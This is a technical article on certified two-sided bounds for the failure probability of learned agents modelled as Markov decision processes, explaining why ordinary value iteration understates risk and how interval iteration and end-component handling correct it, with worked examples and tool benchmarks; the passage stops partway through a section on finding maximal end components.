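# Certified two-sided bounds on the failure probability of a learned agent modelled as a Markov decision process with cycles

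## What does it mean to bound an agent's failure probability from both sides?

Probabilistic model checking methods calculate how likely a system with random behaviour is to do some specified thing, such as crash or reach a goal. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, and a program computes the probability from it. Researchers have recently applied these methods to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take. For such an agent, the quantity of interest is often the failure probability, the chance that it ever reaches a state marked unsafe.

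A two-sided bound on the failure probability is a pair of numbers, with the true probability no lower than the first and no higher than the second. A bound of 0.08 to 0.12 is less informative than an exact answer, but much more useful than an estimate of 0.1 with an unknown error.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with a robot on a grid. Each state is a position of the robot. In each state the robot has a few actions, such as moving in one of the four compass directions or carrying out a task on the spot. The action "move east" usually takes it one cell east, but with some probability the navigation fails and the robot ends up one cell north instead.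 For each action in each state, the transition probabilities add up to 1. If every state has only one action, the model is a Markov chain.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The modeller can still account for relevant history, such as the number of failed attempts so far, by including it in the state, though this increases the number of states.

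A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state, and in a trained agent it is usually a neural network. The networks in Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, take the features of a state as input and output one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. Once training is over, the fixed policy determines the agent's action in every state, so if the environment's probabilities are all known, the result is a Markov chain. The tool that Gross uses builds this chain from the initial state. It computes the network's action there, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for every new state. The network's size and inner workings hardly matter here, since the tool uses only its outputs.

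Some policies randomise. In that case, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) sets out, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is a sum over the actions, each weighted by how often the policy selects it:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The result is again an ordinary Markov chain.

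### What counts as failure

A run of the chain fails if it enters an unsafe state at any point, whatever happens afterwards. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hits an obstacle, which violates the safety requirement wherever the robot goes next. A modeller can therefore make every unsafe state absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves it, without changing the failure probability. A state in which the agent has finished its job safely can also be absorbing.

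The failure probability also depends on the time horizon. With a horizon of k steps, only failures within k steps count, and Bacci and Parker (2020) give a recursion for the probability in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The probability is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other state with no steps left. Otherwise, it is the average of the successors' probabilities with one step fewer to go, weighted by the transition probabilities. With an infinite horizon, the failure probability is the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. A typical requirement in Gross's paper has an infinite horizon and limits the probability that the robot ever collides to 0.01.

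Step-wise methods check an agent's decisions one by one and leave out how the environment responds. Many tools do this, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, count these methods as the most mature in the field. The survey also warns that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety as small errors compound over a long run.

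### An agent that keeps retrying

A simple example is an agent with one working state and two absorbing states, "failed" and "finished". At each step it fails with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.009, and stays in the working state with probability 0.99.

Let p be the probability that it ever fails. After one step it has either failed (which contributes 0.001), finished (which contributes nothing), or returned to the working state, from which its chance of failing is p once more. So

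p = 0.001 + 0.99p

Subtracting 0.99p from both sides gives 0.01p = 0.001, so p = 0.1. This agent has a one in a thousand risk of failure per step and fails in one run out of ten.

The loop is responsible for this. If L is the average number of steps before the agent fails or finishes, then L = 1 + 0.99L, which gives L = 100. A hundred steps on average, at one in a thousand each, comes to 0.1 again. (The equation for p has a single solution only because the agent leaves the loop eventually; if it could stay forever, in what the literature calls an end component, other numbers could satisfy the equation as well.)

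The probability of failure within k steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ), which is about 0.0096 for ten steps and 0.063 for a hundred, and approaches 0.1 as k grows. Testing this agent in ten-step trials would therefore underestimate its eventual failure probability by a factor of about ten.

The example is a toy, but it has the same structure as models fitted to real agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats an agent built on a language model, which plans, calls tools, reads the results and retries, as a Markov chain that ends in success or fatal failure. The method uses a matrix that records the average number of visits to each working state before the chain ends. With only one working state, the matrix is the single number 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The motivating case is a refund agent at a financial company with a measured success rate of 0.72. Its operators want to know what happens under a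 larger step budget, which they can calculate from a chain that fits the agent but not from the success rate alone.

### When the model leaves something open

So far the failure probability has been a single number, but sometimes a choice remains even though the agent's policy is fixed. An adversary may pick the agent's inputs, the environment may respond in one of several ways with no known probability for each, or the modeller may have merged many real states into one to keep the model small.

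Bacci and Parker's method shows how merging states creates choices. They tested it on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. In their models, the physics is deterministic and the randomness comes from faults, in which a command fails to execute or executes twice. The real state consists of continuous quantities such as angle and speed, so there are infinitely many states, which they group into boxes. Within one box, the network may command a push to the left in some places and to the right in others, so they split the box into parts on which its action is constant. The finite model does not record which part the system is in, so the part becomes a choice. They prove that the maximum failure probability over all such choices, for a given number of steps, is an upper bound on the failure probability from every real state in the box.

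When choices in the model are left open, the failure probability has a minimum and a maximum rather than a single value, as Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. However those choices are settled, the true value lies between the two. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, recall the standard result that the maximum and the minimum are each attained by a rule that depends only on the current state, so both can be found without considering choices that depend on the whole history.

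Whether the minimum or the maximum failure probability is relevant depends on whose choices are left open. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) define the "danger" of a state as the minimum probability of reaching the unsafe set. The open choices there are the agent's, so the minimum is the risk that even the most careful policy can't avoid. For a trained agent in a partly unknown environment, the open choices are the environment's, and a cautious engineer looks at the maximum.

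In the retrying agent, suppose that the working state stands for two situations, quiet and busy. When it is quiet, the probabilities are as before. When it is busy, the agent fails with probability 0.003 and finishes with probability 0.007. If the model does not record which situation holds at each step, the lowest possible failure probability is 0.1 (always quiet) and the highest is 0.003/0.01 = 0.3 (always busy). Any mixture of the two gives a failure probability between these values.

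### What each side is for

The upper bound supports a claim of safety. If the bounds are 0.08 and 0.12 and the failure probability must be at most 0.15, the upper bound proves that the model meets the requirement, without the exact value. If the limit is 0.05, the lower bound proves that the model violates it. If the limit is 0.1, tighter bounds are needed to decide. A smaller gap between the bounds means the failure probability is known more precisely, and bounds of 0 and 1 give no information about it.

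People tend to neglect the lower bound, but a lower bound above zero proves that failure is possible, which can be hard to establish. Nazeri and colleagues studied the probability that a language model produces harmful text in response to one fixed prompt. In their example, with output randomness set fairly low, sampling produced no harmful text, so the standard statistical interval started at zero. That result is compatible with both a perfectly safe model and one that is harmful once in a million answers. Their method explores part of the tree of possible outputs and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The unexplored part can only add to the total, so the sum never exceeds the true probability.

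When the model leaves choices open, a lower bound on the minimum failure probability holds however those choices are made. A lower bound on the maximum proves only that some way of making them is that risky, and if the model merges states, the real system may not be able to behave that way. For the merged quiet-and-busy agent, 0.3 is the correct maximum, but it is evidence of a real risk of 0.3 only if the agent can be busy all the time.

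### Numerical gap, abstraction gap and model error

An interval from 0.1 to 0.3 can come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which it is.

The two bounds may differ because the computation is unfinished. Model checkers usually approach the answer by repeated updates, because exact methods become slow on large models. If a program bounds the plain retrying agent's failure probability between 0.09 and 0.11, the true value for the model is still exactly 0.1, and running the program longer will bring the bounds together. The distance between them is the numerical gap. Brázdil and colleagues recount that until roughly the mid-2010s, the popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop and computed only a lower bound by this method, so users could not see the gap. A lower bound on failure probability, taken alone, makes the agent look safer than it is.

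The distance between 0.1 and 0.3 in the quiet-and-busy version is a different kind of gap, called the abstraction gap. It is the difference between the lowest and highest failure probabilities that the open choices allow. Both ends are exact, so more computation changes neither. The abstraction gap also arises in an interval MDP, where each transition probability is known only to lie in a range. Shrinking it requires putting information back into the model, for instance by splitting the working state in two and recording how the agent passes from quiet to busy.

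A model can have both genuine choices and artificial ones introduced by merging, and Kattenbelt and colleagues argue for keeping them apart. They treat the merged model as a game between two players, one making the choices in the original system and the other making those that merging introduced. This gives one pair of bounds for the original minimum probability and another for the original maximum. They describe an extreme case in which the minimum is close to 0, the maximum is close to 1, and the analysis bounds both almost exactly. Treating all the choices alike would give only an interval from 0 to 1, which could make a nearly perfect abstraction look worthless.

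Neither gap covers the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose the real agent fails with probability 0.002 per step and finishes with probability 0.008, so its overall failure probability is 0.2. A program given the original numbers will still return an interval of width one in a million around 0.1, which is correct for the model but excludes the agent's true failure probability. The loop turns an error of 0.001 per step into an error of 0.1 overall.

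Katoen (2007) said in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on model checking, that verification is "only as good as the model of the system". He called testing an essential complement because model checking examines models and not the built system. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies the same caution to Markov chains fitted to records of agents at work, whose outputs are meaningful only if statistical checks support the fit.

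### Why discounting changes the question

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, often about 0.99. The failure probability has no such factor. Gross and Spieker note that the probability of reaching a target equals the usual reinforcement learning value if the agent receives a reward of 1 on entering the target, no other reward, and γ is exactly 1.

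With a smaller γ, the calculation gives a different quantity. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines discounted reachability as the average of γ to the power of the arrival time, counting a run that never arrives as zero, and proves that it approaches the plain probability as γ tends to 1. The retrying agent's true failure probability is 0.1, but the discounted figure is 0.001γ/(1 − 0.99γ), which is 0.091 at γ = 0.999, 0.050 at γ = 0.99 and 0.008 at γ = 0.9.

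Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, show that a suitably scaled discounted safety value is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, where the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the average run lasts about a hundred steps. The discounted value is the right one to use if the agent really does stop that way. Li and colleagues, however, use discounting because each discounted update shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous value, so there is exactly one solution and repeated updating converges to it. The undiscounted equations generally lack this property.

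According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies the probability of arriving safely at a base region, the discounted and undiscounted values of a fixed policy are above zero in the same states, so discounting preserves whether arrival is possible. The discounted value also favours early arrival, which is reasonable when the destination is safe. When the destination is failure, discounting makes late failures count for less, which can reverse a comparison between agents. For example, a second agent that fails on its first step with probability 0.06 and otherwise finishes safely is safer than the retrying agent, which fails with probability 0.1. But when failures are discounted at γ = 0.99, the second agent scores 0.059 and the retrying agent 0.050, so the retrying agent looks safer.

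## Why does ordinary value iteration understate risk, and how does interval iteration correct it?

Most model checkers compute failure probabilities by value iteration. For each state, the program keeps an estimate of the probability of failing from there and repeatedly recalculates it from the estimates for the state's successors. If the estimates start at zero, they rise towards the true values and never exceed them, so the program has a lower bound whenever it stops. But the usual stopping rule doesn't measure how far that bound is below the true value.

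### What k updates compute

Before the first update, the estimate is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. Write xₖ(s) for the estimate in state s after k updates. For the maximum failure probability, each update is

xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′)

The sum runs over the successors s′, and the maximum is taken over the actions available in s. For the minimum failure probability, min replaces max. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and states from which the process can't fail keep the value 0. In a Markov chain, the update is a weighted average of the successors' values.

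At each step, the retrying agent fails with probability 0.001, finishes with probability 0.009 and otherwise tries again. The first update gives 0.001, the second gives 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199, and the third gives about 0.00297. These are the probabilities of having failed within one, two and three steps.

The same holds for every MDP, as Haddad and Monmege (2016) prove in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*. After k updates, the estimate is exactly the maximum (or minimum) probability of failing within k steps. This follows by induction, because the update is Bacci and Parker's finite-horizon recursion with a choice of action added. The starting values are correct for zero steps. If xₖ is correct for k steps, the riskiest first action over k + 1 steps is the one with the largest average of xₖ over its successors, and the update uses that action's average. The argument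 for the minimum is the same, with the least risky action instead.

Value iteration approaches an infinite-horizon failure probability through a series of finite-horizon ones. After k updates, every run still undecided after k steps counts as a run that never fails. A run of the retrying agent that would fail at step 300 contributes nothing to the estimate until the 300th update.

The estimates never decrease as k grows, because a longer horizon includes all the failures of a shorter one. They also can't exceed 1, so they converge. Their limit is the smallest fixed point of the update (the smallest set of values that another update would leave unchanged), which equals the true failure probability in every state. The method is therefore correct in the limit, but a program has to stop at some finite k.

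### Why a small last change proves little

Value iteration usually stops when two successive sets of estimates are close. The absolute test is met once no state's estimate has changed by more than a tolerance ε. The relative test first divides each change by the new estimate, so the test is stricter for small probabilities.

Suppose the tolerance for the retrying agent is 0.0001, under the absolute rule. The k-th update raises the estimate by 0.001 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, which first drops below 0.0001 at step 231. The program stops there and returns 0.0902. The true value is 0.1, so the error is 0.0098, about a hundred times the tolerance. If the requirement were a failure probability of at most 0.095, the agent would wrongly pass.

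It is easy to see where the factor comes from. Each change is 0.99 times the one before, so if the last change was c, the changes still to come add up to

c × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = c × 0.99/0.01 = 99c

If the agent stayed in its loop with probability 0.999 per step, the factor would be 999. The last change measures the speed of the computation, and when the agent rarely leaves a loop, the computation slows long before it is accurate.

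In a more extreme case, the agent is ten thousand times slower, so in each step it fails with probability 0.0000001 and finishes with probability 0.0000009. It still fails in one run out of ten. With a tolerance of one millionth, the absolute rule stops the iteration after the first update, because the estimate has changed only from 0 to 0.0000001. The program then reports a failure probability of one in ten million.

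The relative rule does better here but still stops too early. The first change is 100 per cent of the new estimate, so the program continues. It stops after roughly 693,000 updates, when the estimate is about 0.05, half the true value. For the original retrying agent, a relative tolerance of 0.0001 gives 0.0990, an error of one per cent, which is again about a hundred times the tolerance.

With a discount factor γ, each update would multiply differences between estimates by at most γ. The remaining error would then be at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change, so a program could divide its tolerance by that factor to decide when to stop. In the retrying agent, the 0.99 probability of staying in the loop plays the same role as γ. A large undiscounted model does not specify such a number, and how quickly its estimates converge depends on how all its loops interact.

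### Haddad and Monmege's chain

Haddad and Monmege give a small Markov chain on which value iteration has a very large error. With its parameter n set to 10, the chain has 21 states, numbered 0 to 20. The process starts in state 10. State 0 is the target, which here means failure, state 20 is safe, and both are absorbing. From state 10, the process moves to state 9 or 11 with probability 1/2 each. From any other non-absorbing state, it moves one state further from state 10 or returns there, with probability 1/2 each. By symmetry, the probability of ending in state 0 is 0.5.

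Reaching either end takes nine lucky steps in a row after the first move. Most attempts fail, and solving the equations for the average run length gives 1,534 steps.

Value iteration starts with 1 in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. After one update, state 1 has the value 1/2. After two, state 2 has 1/4, and so on up the arm. The middle state, which is the starting state, first gets a value above zero, 1/1024, at the tenth update. That is the largest change in the chain at that update, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the absolute rule is satisfied and the program stops.

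They ran this in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. Under the absolute rule, it returned 0.000977 after 10 steps, about 500 times too low. Under the relative rule, it returned 0.198 after 780 steps. Both times, PRISM reported that the iteration had converged and gave no warning.

*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) tested three model checkers, including PRISM, on an example of this kind, and all three failed. On a version with 41 states and a true value of 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.194 and MRMC returned 0.

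When the model leaves choices open, stopping early can also hide which choice is the worst. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows this by adding a second action to the chain. In any state along an arm, the process can jump straight to one of the two ends, with probability 1/2 each. Value iteration gives the jump its value of 0.5 immediately, but needs a great many updates to show that walking gives a higher maximum probability of reaching the target in every state except the last one before the wrong end. The true minimum and maximum are 1/3 and 2/3, but with arms of length 20, ordinary value iteration in two different tools gave 0.247 and 0.500. If the target is failure, the computation understates the worst-case probability by 1/6 (0.500 instead of 2/3) and settles on the wrong worst-case behaviour.

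### Interval iteration step by step

Haddad and Monmege first published a remedy in 2014, called interval iteration, which runs the same update from above as well. Brázdil and colleagues arrived at a similar idea at the same time, with a learning algorithm that updates only some of the states.

1. Find the states whose value needs no calculation. Unsafe states have the value 1, and absorbing states in which the run has ended safely have the value 0. If the process could stay forever among the remaining states, the model needs a repair first, which the next section explains.
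2. Give every other state two estimates, a lower one x₀(s) = 0 and an upper one y₀(s) = 1.
3. Apply the update formula to the lower estimates and, separately, to the upper estimates.
4. Find the state in which the two estimates are furthest apart. If the distance there is at most ε, stop and return both sets. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

The true value stays between the two estimates because the update is monotone, meaning that larger inputs never give smaller outputs. Let v(s) be the true failure probability. If xₖ(s′) ≤ v(s′) in every successor s′, then for each action the weighted average of the xₖ(s′) is no larger than that of the v(s′), and this remains true after taking the maximum or minimum over actions. Since the update leaves v unchanged, xₖ₊₁(s) ≤ v(s). The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that yₖ never falls below v. The bounds hold at the start because 0 ≤ v(s)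 ≤ 1, and every update keeps them valid, so the iteration can stop at any time.

The lower estimates rise to the smallest fixed point and the upper estimates fall to the largest, so the bounds meet only if these two fixed points are equal.

Suppose there were two different fixed points, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. For the difference in a state to still be d after an update, some action must lead only to states where the difference is also d, because an average of differences equals the maximum only if all of them do. The process could therefore stay among the states that differ by d forever by always choosing such actions. But the difference is zero in the absorbing states, whose values are fixed at 0 and 1. If every possible behaviour eventually ends in an absorbing state, the process can't avoid them forever, so there can't be a second fixed point. For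 the retrying agent, this means that p = 0.001 + 0.99p has only one solution.

Under this condition, Haddad and Monmege's theorem guarantees that when the algorithm stops, the true value of every state lies in its interval and no interval is wider than ε. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so the guarantee does not cover rounding errors.

After k updates, the upper estimate is the probability that the run has not yet ended safely. It counts every undecided run as a failure, whereas the lower estimate counts it as a success. In a Markov chain, the width of the interval is exactly the probability that the run is still undecided.

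For the retrying agent, the lower estimate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ) and the upper estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99ᵏ, so the gap between them is 0.99ᵏ.

| Updates | Last change of the lower estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00091 | 0.0096 | 0.9139 | 0.9044 |
| 100 | 0.00037 | 0.0634 | 0.4294 | 0.3660 |
| 231 | 0.000099 | 0.0902 | 0.1883 | 0.0981 |
| 500 | 0.0000066 | 0.0993 | 0.1059 | 0.0066 |
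| 1,375 | 0.000000001 | 0.0999999 | 0.1000009 | 0.000001 |

At step 231, where the ordinary rule stops with a tolerance of 0.0001, the width is still almost 0.1. The width falls to one millionth after 1,375 updates.

On the 21-state chain, with a tolerance of 0.001, Haddad and Monmege's implementation took 10,548 steps and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. PRISM took less than a thousandth as many steps under the absolute rule, but nearly all of the extra steps were necessary because almost every run of the chain is still undecided after ten steps.

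### Stopping sooner

Checking the failure probability against a limit doesn't always require a narrow interval. For the retrying agent, the upper bound shows at step 288 that the probability is below 0.15, and the lower bound shows at step 69 that it is above 0.05. Only a limit close to 0.1 requires a long computation.

Interval iteration can also stop sooner if fewer states are checked. The usual rule is to continue until the interval is narrow in every state, but an engineer may care only about the state in which the agent starts. Haddad and Monmege describe a chain of n states whose last state has a loop that the process leaves slowly. Because the process seldom reaches that state, its uncertainty hardly affects the starting state. With n = 20 and a tolerance of about two millionths, the starting state's interval is narrow enough after 19 updates, while the last state's interval takes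 257.

Some programs return only the midpoint of the interval. Mohagheghi and Salehi (2020) present the algorithm this way in *Accelerating Interval Iteration for Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes*. They can stop when the interval is 2ε wide, because the midpoint is then within ε of the true value. For the retrying agent and an ε of one millionth, this saves 69 of the 1,375 updates. The saving does not seem worthwhile for a safety claim, because one wants to report the upper bound, and the midpoint may lie below the true failure probability. The midpoint of a wide interval can also be inaccurate. At step 231 it is 0.139, which is further from the true value of 0.1 than either the lower bound or the requirement of 0.095.

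### How many steps can it take?

Haddad and Monmege also prove a limit on the number of updates. It depends on η, the smallest nonzero transition probability, and on a depth I, found by sorting the states into layers. Layer 0 contains the absorbing states. Each later layer contains the remaining states in which every action has some chance of leading into an earlier layer. I is the number of the last layer. If the process can't stay undecided forever, the layers include every state.

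From any state, whatever actions it takes, the process has a path of at most I steps down to layer 0. Each step on that path has probability at least η, so the run ends within I steps with probability at least ηᴵ and is still undecided with probability at most 1 − ηᴵ. The same reasoning applies to each later block of I steps, so the probability that the run is still undecided after n blocks is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ.

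In a chain, the width of the interval after k steps equals the probability of being undecided, which means having neither failed nor ended safely. When the model has choices, the width is at most this probability under a particular rule for choosing actions. For the minimum failure probability, that rule is the one that makes failure within k steps least likely. The lower estimate is the probability of having failed under that rule. The upper estimate is a minimum over all rules, so it is at most the probability of not having ended safely under that rule. The difference is therefore at most the probability of being undecided. A similar argument covers the maximum.

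It follows that interval iteration reaches a width of ε after at most

I × ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − ηᴵ)⌉

updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. When ηᴵ is small, this is close to I × ln(1/ε)/ηᴵ.

The tolerance has only a mild effect on the number of updates, because it enters through a logarithm. For the retrying agent, each further decimal place takes about 229 more updates. Rare exits matter much more, since an agent that leaves its loop a tenth as often needs about ten times as many updates. The slowed-down agent from earlier, which leaves its loop once in a million steps, needs 13.8 million updates to reach a width of one millionth, even though its model has only three states.

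Exits can be rare even when no transition probability is small. In Haddad and Monmege's chain, every transition out of the undecided states has probability 1/2, but leaving them takes several lucky steps in a row, and each state added to both arms roughly doubles the average number of steps before leaving. For n = 20, the average is about 1.6 million steps. An agent that must complete ten fragile stages in a row, and restarts from the beginning after any mistake, has the same structure.

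The bound is usually pessimistic. For the retrying agent, I is 1 and η is 0.001, so the bound for a width of one millionth is 13,809 updates, ten times the number needed. It is this high because it is calculated using only the probability of the least likely exit, failure, and leaves out the more common one. For the 21-state chain and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound is 70,710 updates, while the algorithm took 10,548.

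Haddad and Monmege note that the bound also lets a program delay computing the upper sequence. The program can compute only the lower estimates for n steps, add the largest width the theorem permits to obtain valid upper estimates, and then continue with both. In favourable cases this saves almost half the work. In principle, enough updates would even determine the exact value, because the true probabilities are fractions with bounded denominators, and a narrow enough interval contains only one such fraction. But the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the number of states, so computing the exact value this way is of little practical use.

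### What happens on realistic models?

Baier and colleagues tested whether value iteration also gives inaccurate results on ordinary models, not just on a 21-state chain built to cause trouble. They used the PRISM benchmark suite, a collection of case studies for comparing tools, and ran value iteration on 294 combinations of a model and a property with a tolerance of one millionth. They compared the results with exact values or, where those weren't available, with the results of interval iteration.

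Under the absolute rule, the error was larger than one millionth in 67 of the 294 cases. Of these, 34 were among the 184 cases where the result was a probability. In the rest, it was an average, such as the expected number of steps. Most of the errors were small. Only four of the probabilities were off by more than 0.0001, and none by more than 0.001. The largest error was in an expected number of steps, for which value iteration with the relative rule gave about 3,262.7 instead of 3,267.

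That is fairly reassuring, but in separate work they found a much worse case, a simplified model of an error handler based on a published method for tolerating hardware faults. Nobody had designed it to cause trouble. With the same tolerance of one millionth, value iteration gave a probability of 0.3286 and interval iteration gave 0.6871. Nothing in the ordinary rule's output distinguishes this case from the harmless ones.

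Hartmanns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 80 newer and harder problems, again with a tolerance of one millionth, but counted a result as wrong only if it was off by more than one part in a thousand. Ordinary value iteration gave 5 wrong results in Storm, another widely used model checker, and 7 in the tool mcsta. They chose the problems partly for their difficulty, so we can't infer from these figures how often value iteration goes wrong on an average model.

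Interval iteration gave no wrong results in Storm but 12 in mcsta, which were attributed at least partly to bugs in the preprocessing of models with endless loops. A convergence theorem applies to the algorithm and doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it. Storm's interval iteration solved 77 of the 80 problems within the 15-minute limit, while ordinary value iteration in the same tool gave 74 correct answers.

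The extra computation was moderate in both studies. Each round of interval iteration does two updates per state, and it may need more rounds. Baier and colleagues found one case in which the number of rounds rose from 5 to 159, but the rise was small for most benchmarks. It was also smaller for probabilities than for expected values. The upper estimates of a probability can start at 1, but an expected number of steps has no such upper bound, and much of their paper is about how to find one. The largest relative increases in running time were for models that value iteration had solved in under a second. Hartmanns and colleagues still found ordinary value iteration the fastest method overall.

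Baier and colleagues save time by dividing the states into groups within which every state can reach every other, then solving the groups in order, starting with those nearest the end. States in a finished group need no further updates. The finished groups supply only intervals, not exact values, to the groups before them, but Baier and colleagues prove that intervals narrower than ε at the exits of a group don't by themselves cause a gap of ε or more inside it. Solving one group at a time reduced the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more on many benchmarks. Mohagheghi and Salehi save work by updating the two bounds separately, so that the program doesn't keep updating a bound that has settled while it waits for the other. On their example, a model of a protocol for reaching agreement between processes, the standard method took 38,600 rounds.

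### What the tools do by default

Despite these results, model checkers mostly haven't switched to interval iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues report that all the tools in QComp, a competition for probabilistic model checkers, use some variant of value iteration by default.

PRISM's download page lists 4.11, first released on 9 October 2026, as the current version. According to the manual page *Solution methods and options*, PRISM still uses ordinary value iteration for MDPs by default, with the relative stopping rule and a tolerance of one millionth. For Markov chains, it solves linear equations instead, but its iterative methods use the same kind of stopping rule. For either type of model, the user must request interval iteration with the option `-intervaliter`.

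Storm also uses value iteration by default, with a precision of one millionth, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026). The paper's running example is a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Value iteration, policy iteration (which improves a policy step by step) and a sound method called optimistic value iteration all give a maximum winning probability of 0.63136 to five decimal places. The ordinary stopping rule does no harm here, presumably because the game moves steadily towards its end and lasts only about 22 rounds on average. The sound method took 0.018 seconds and value iteration 0.015, so a guarantee would have added very little time on this model.

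Users who turn on interval iteration in PRISM may also have to raise the iteration limit. Haddad and Monmege's implementation needed 10,548 iterations for a model with 21 states, but PRISM stops with an error after 10,000 by default. The error is still preferable to the incorrect result of 0.000977.

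## What happens to the bounds when the system can loop forever?

Interval iteration can narrow its bounds to any desired width only if every possible behaviour eventually ends in an absorbing state. The retrying agent meets this condition, because each attempt has a one per cent chance of ending the run. Many models with open choices don't meet it. Their bounds are still correct, but the gap between them can stop shrinking, even with further updates.

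### Two kinds of loop

The retrying agent is still in its loop after k steps with probability 0.99ᵏ, which tends to zero. A loop like this slows the computation, but the bounds do meet in the end. Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025), in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, call it a probabilistic cycle, and contrast it with a sure cycle, which some choice of actions can keep going forever. The usual name for a sure cycle is an end component. It consists of a set of states and some of their actions, with two properties:

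1. None of these actions can lead out of the set.
2. From each state in the set, the process can reach every other one using only these actions.

The retrying agent's working state is not an end component, because its only action can lead out. A state in an end component may also have actions that lead out, and the process then stays inside only as long as the policy doesn't pick them.

*Revelations* (2024) restates a theorem about end components that de Alfaro proved in 1997. For each end component, some way of choosing actions keeps the process inside it forever. Conversely, whatever the choices, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. So with probability 1, a run fails, finishes, or loops forever in some other end component.

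In a Markov chain each state has only one action, so an end component has no exit. If it contains no unsafe state, a run that enters it never fails. The simplest case is the "finished" state, which leads only to itself. Its equation is p = p, which every number satisfies, so its upper estimate would stay at 1 without a correction. The program searches the graph for all states with no path to an unsafe state and sets their upper estimates to 0. Every remaining loop eventually ends, so the bounds converge. An engineer who has a fixed policy and knows every probability in the environment needs no other correction.

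### Adding a "wait" choice

Open choices cause trouble because they allow an end component to have an exit. Suppose the retrying agent's working state has a second action, "wait", which always returns to the same state. The action "try" still fails with probability 0.001, finishes with probability 0.009 and otherwise stays in the working state. The working state and "wait" now form an end component.

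The true maximum failure probability is still 0.1, because waiting only postpones the attempts. The true minimum is 0, because an agent that waits forever never fails.

For the maximum, each update replaces the estimate x by the larger of 0.001 + 0.99x (the value of "try") and x (the value of "wait"). The lower estimate starts at 0 and rises towards 0.1 as before, because "try" has the larger value at every update. The upper estimate starts at 1, where "try" gives 0.991 and "wait" gives 1, so it stays at 1 after every update.

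For the minimum, the update takes the smaller of the two numbers. The lower estimate stays at 0, which is correct. The upper estimate falls because "try" gives a smaller number than "wait" while x is above 0.1, but the estimate never falls below 0.1.

| Updates | Maximum: lower | Maximum: upper | Minimum: lower | Minimum: upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0634 | 1 | 0 | 0.4294 |
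| 500 | 0.0993 | 1 | 0 | 0.1059 |
| 1,375 | 0.0999999 | 1 | 0 | 0.1000009 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| True value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both problems arise because the update has many fixed points. For the maximum, x is a fixed point if "try" gives no more than x, which means 0.001 + 0.99x ≤ x. This holds for every x from 0.1 to 1. For the minimum, x is a fixed point if "try" gives no less than x, which holds for every x from 0 to 0.1. The true value is the smallest fixed point in both cases, but the upper estimates converge to the largest, which is 1 for the maximum and 0.1 for the minimum.

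This problem does not affect ordinary value iteration, which computes only the lower estimates. An engineer who switches to interval iteration for its guarantee may therefore find that the program no longer stops. The engineer will at least notice this failure, whereas ordinary value iteration can stop far too early without any visible sign.

An end component can also keep the upper bounds of states outside it from converging to the true values. Haddad and Monmege give an example with two states, s and s′, each with an action that leads to the other with certainty. State s′ has a second action, which fails with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends safely. The true maximum failure probability is 0.5 from both states, but their upper estimates stay at 1 because each update can copy the 1 from the other state. A third state, t, is not in any loop. It fails with probability 0.2, ends safely with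 probability 0.3 and moves into the pair with probability 0.5. Its true maximum is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, but its upper estimate settles at 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, which is 0.25 too high.

### Finding the end components

If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component. Each state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component, meaning one not contained in a larger end component. Haddad and Monmege find the maximal end components with a known algorithm that keeps a list of candidate sets and starts with the whole model as the only candidate.

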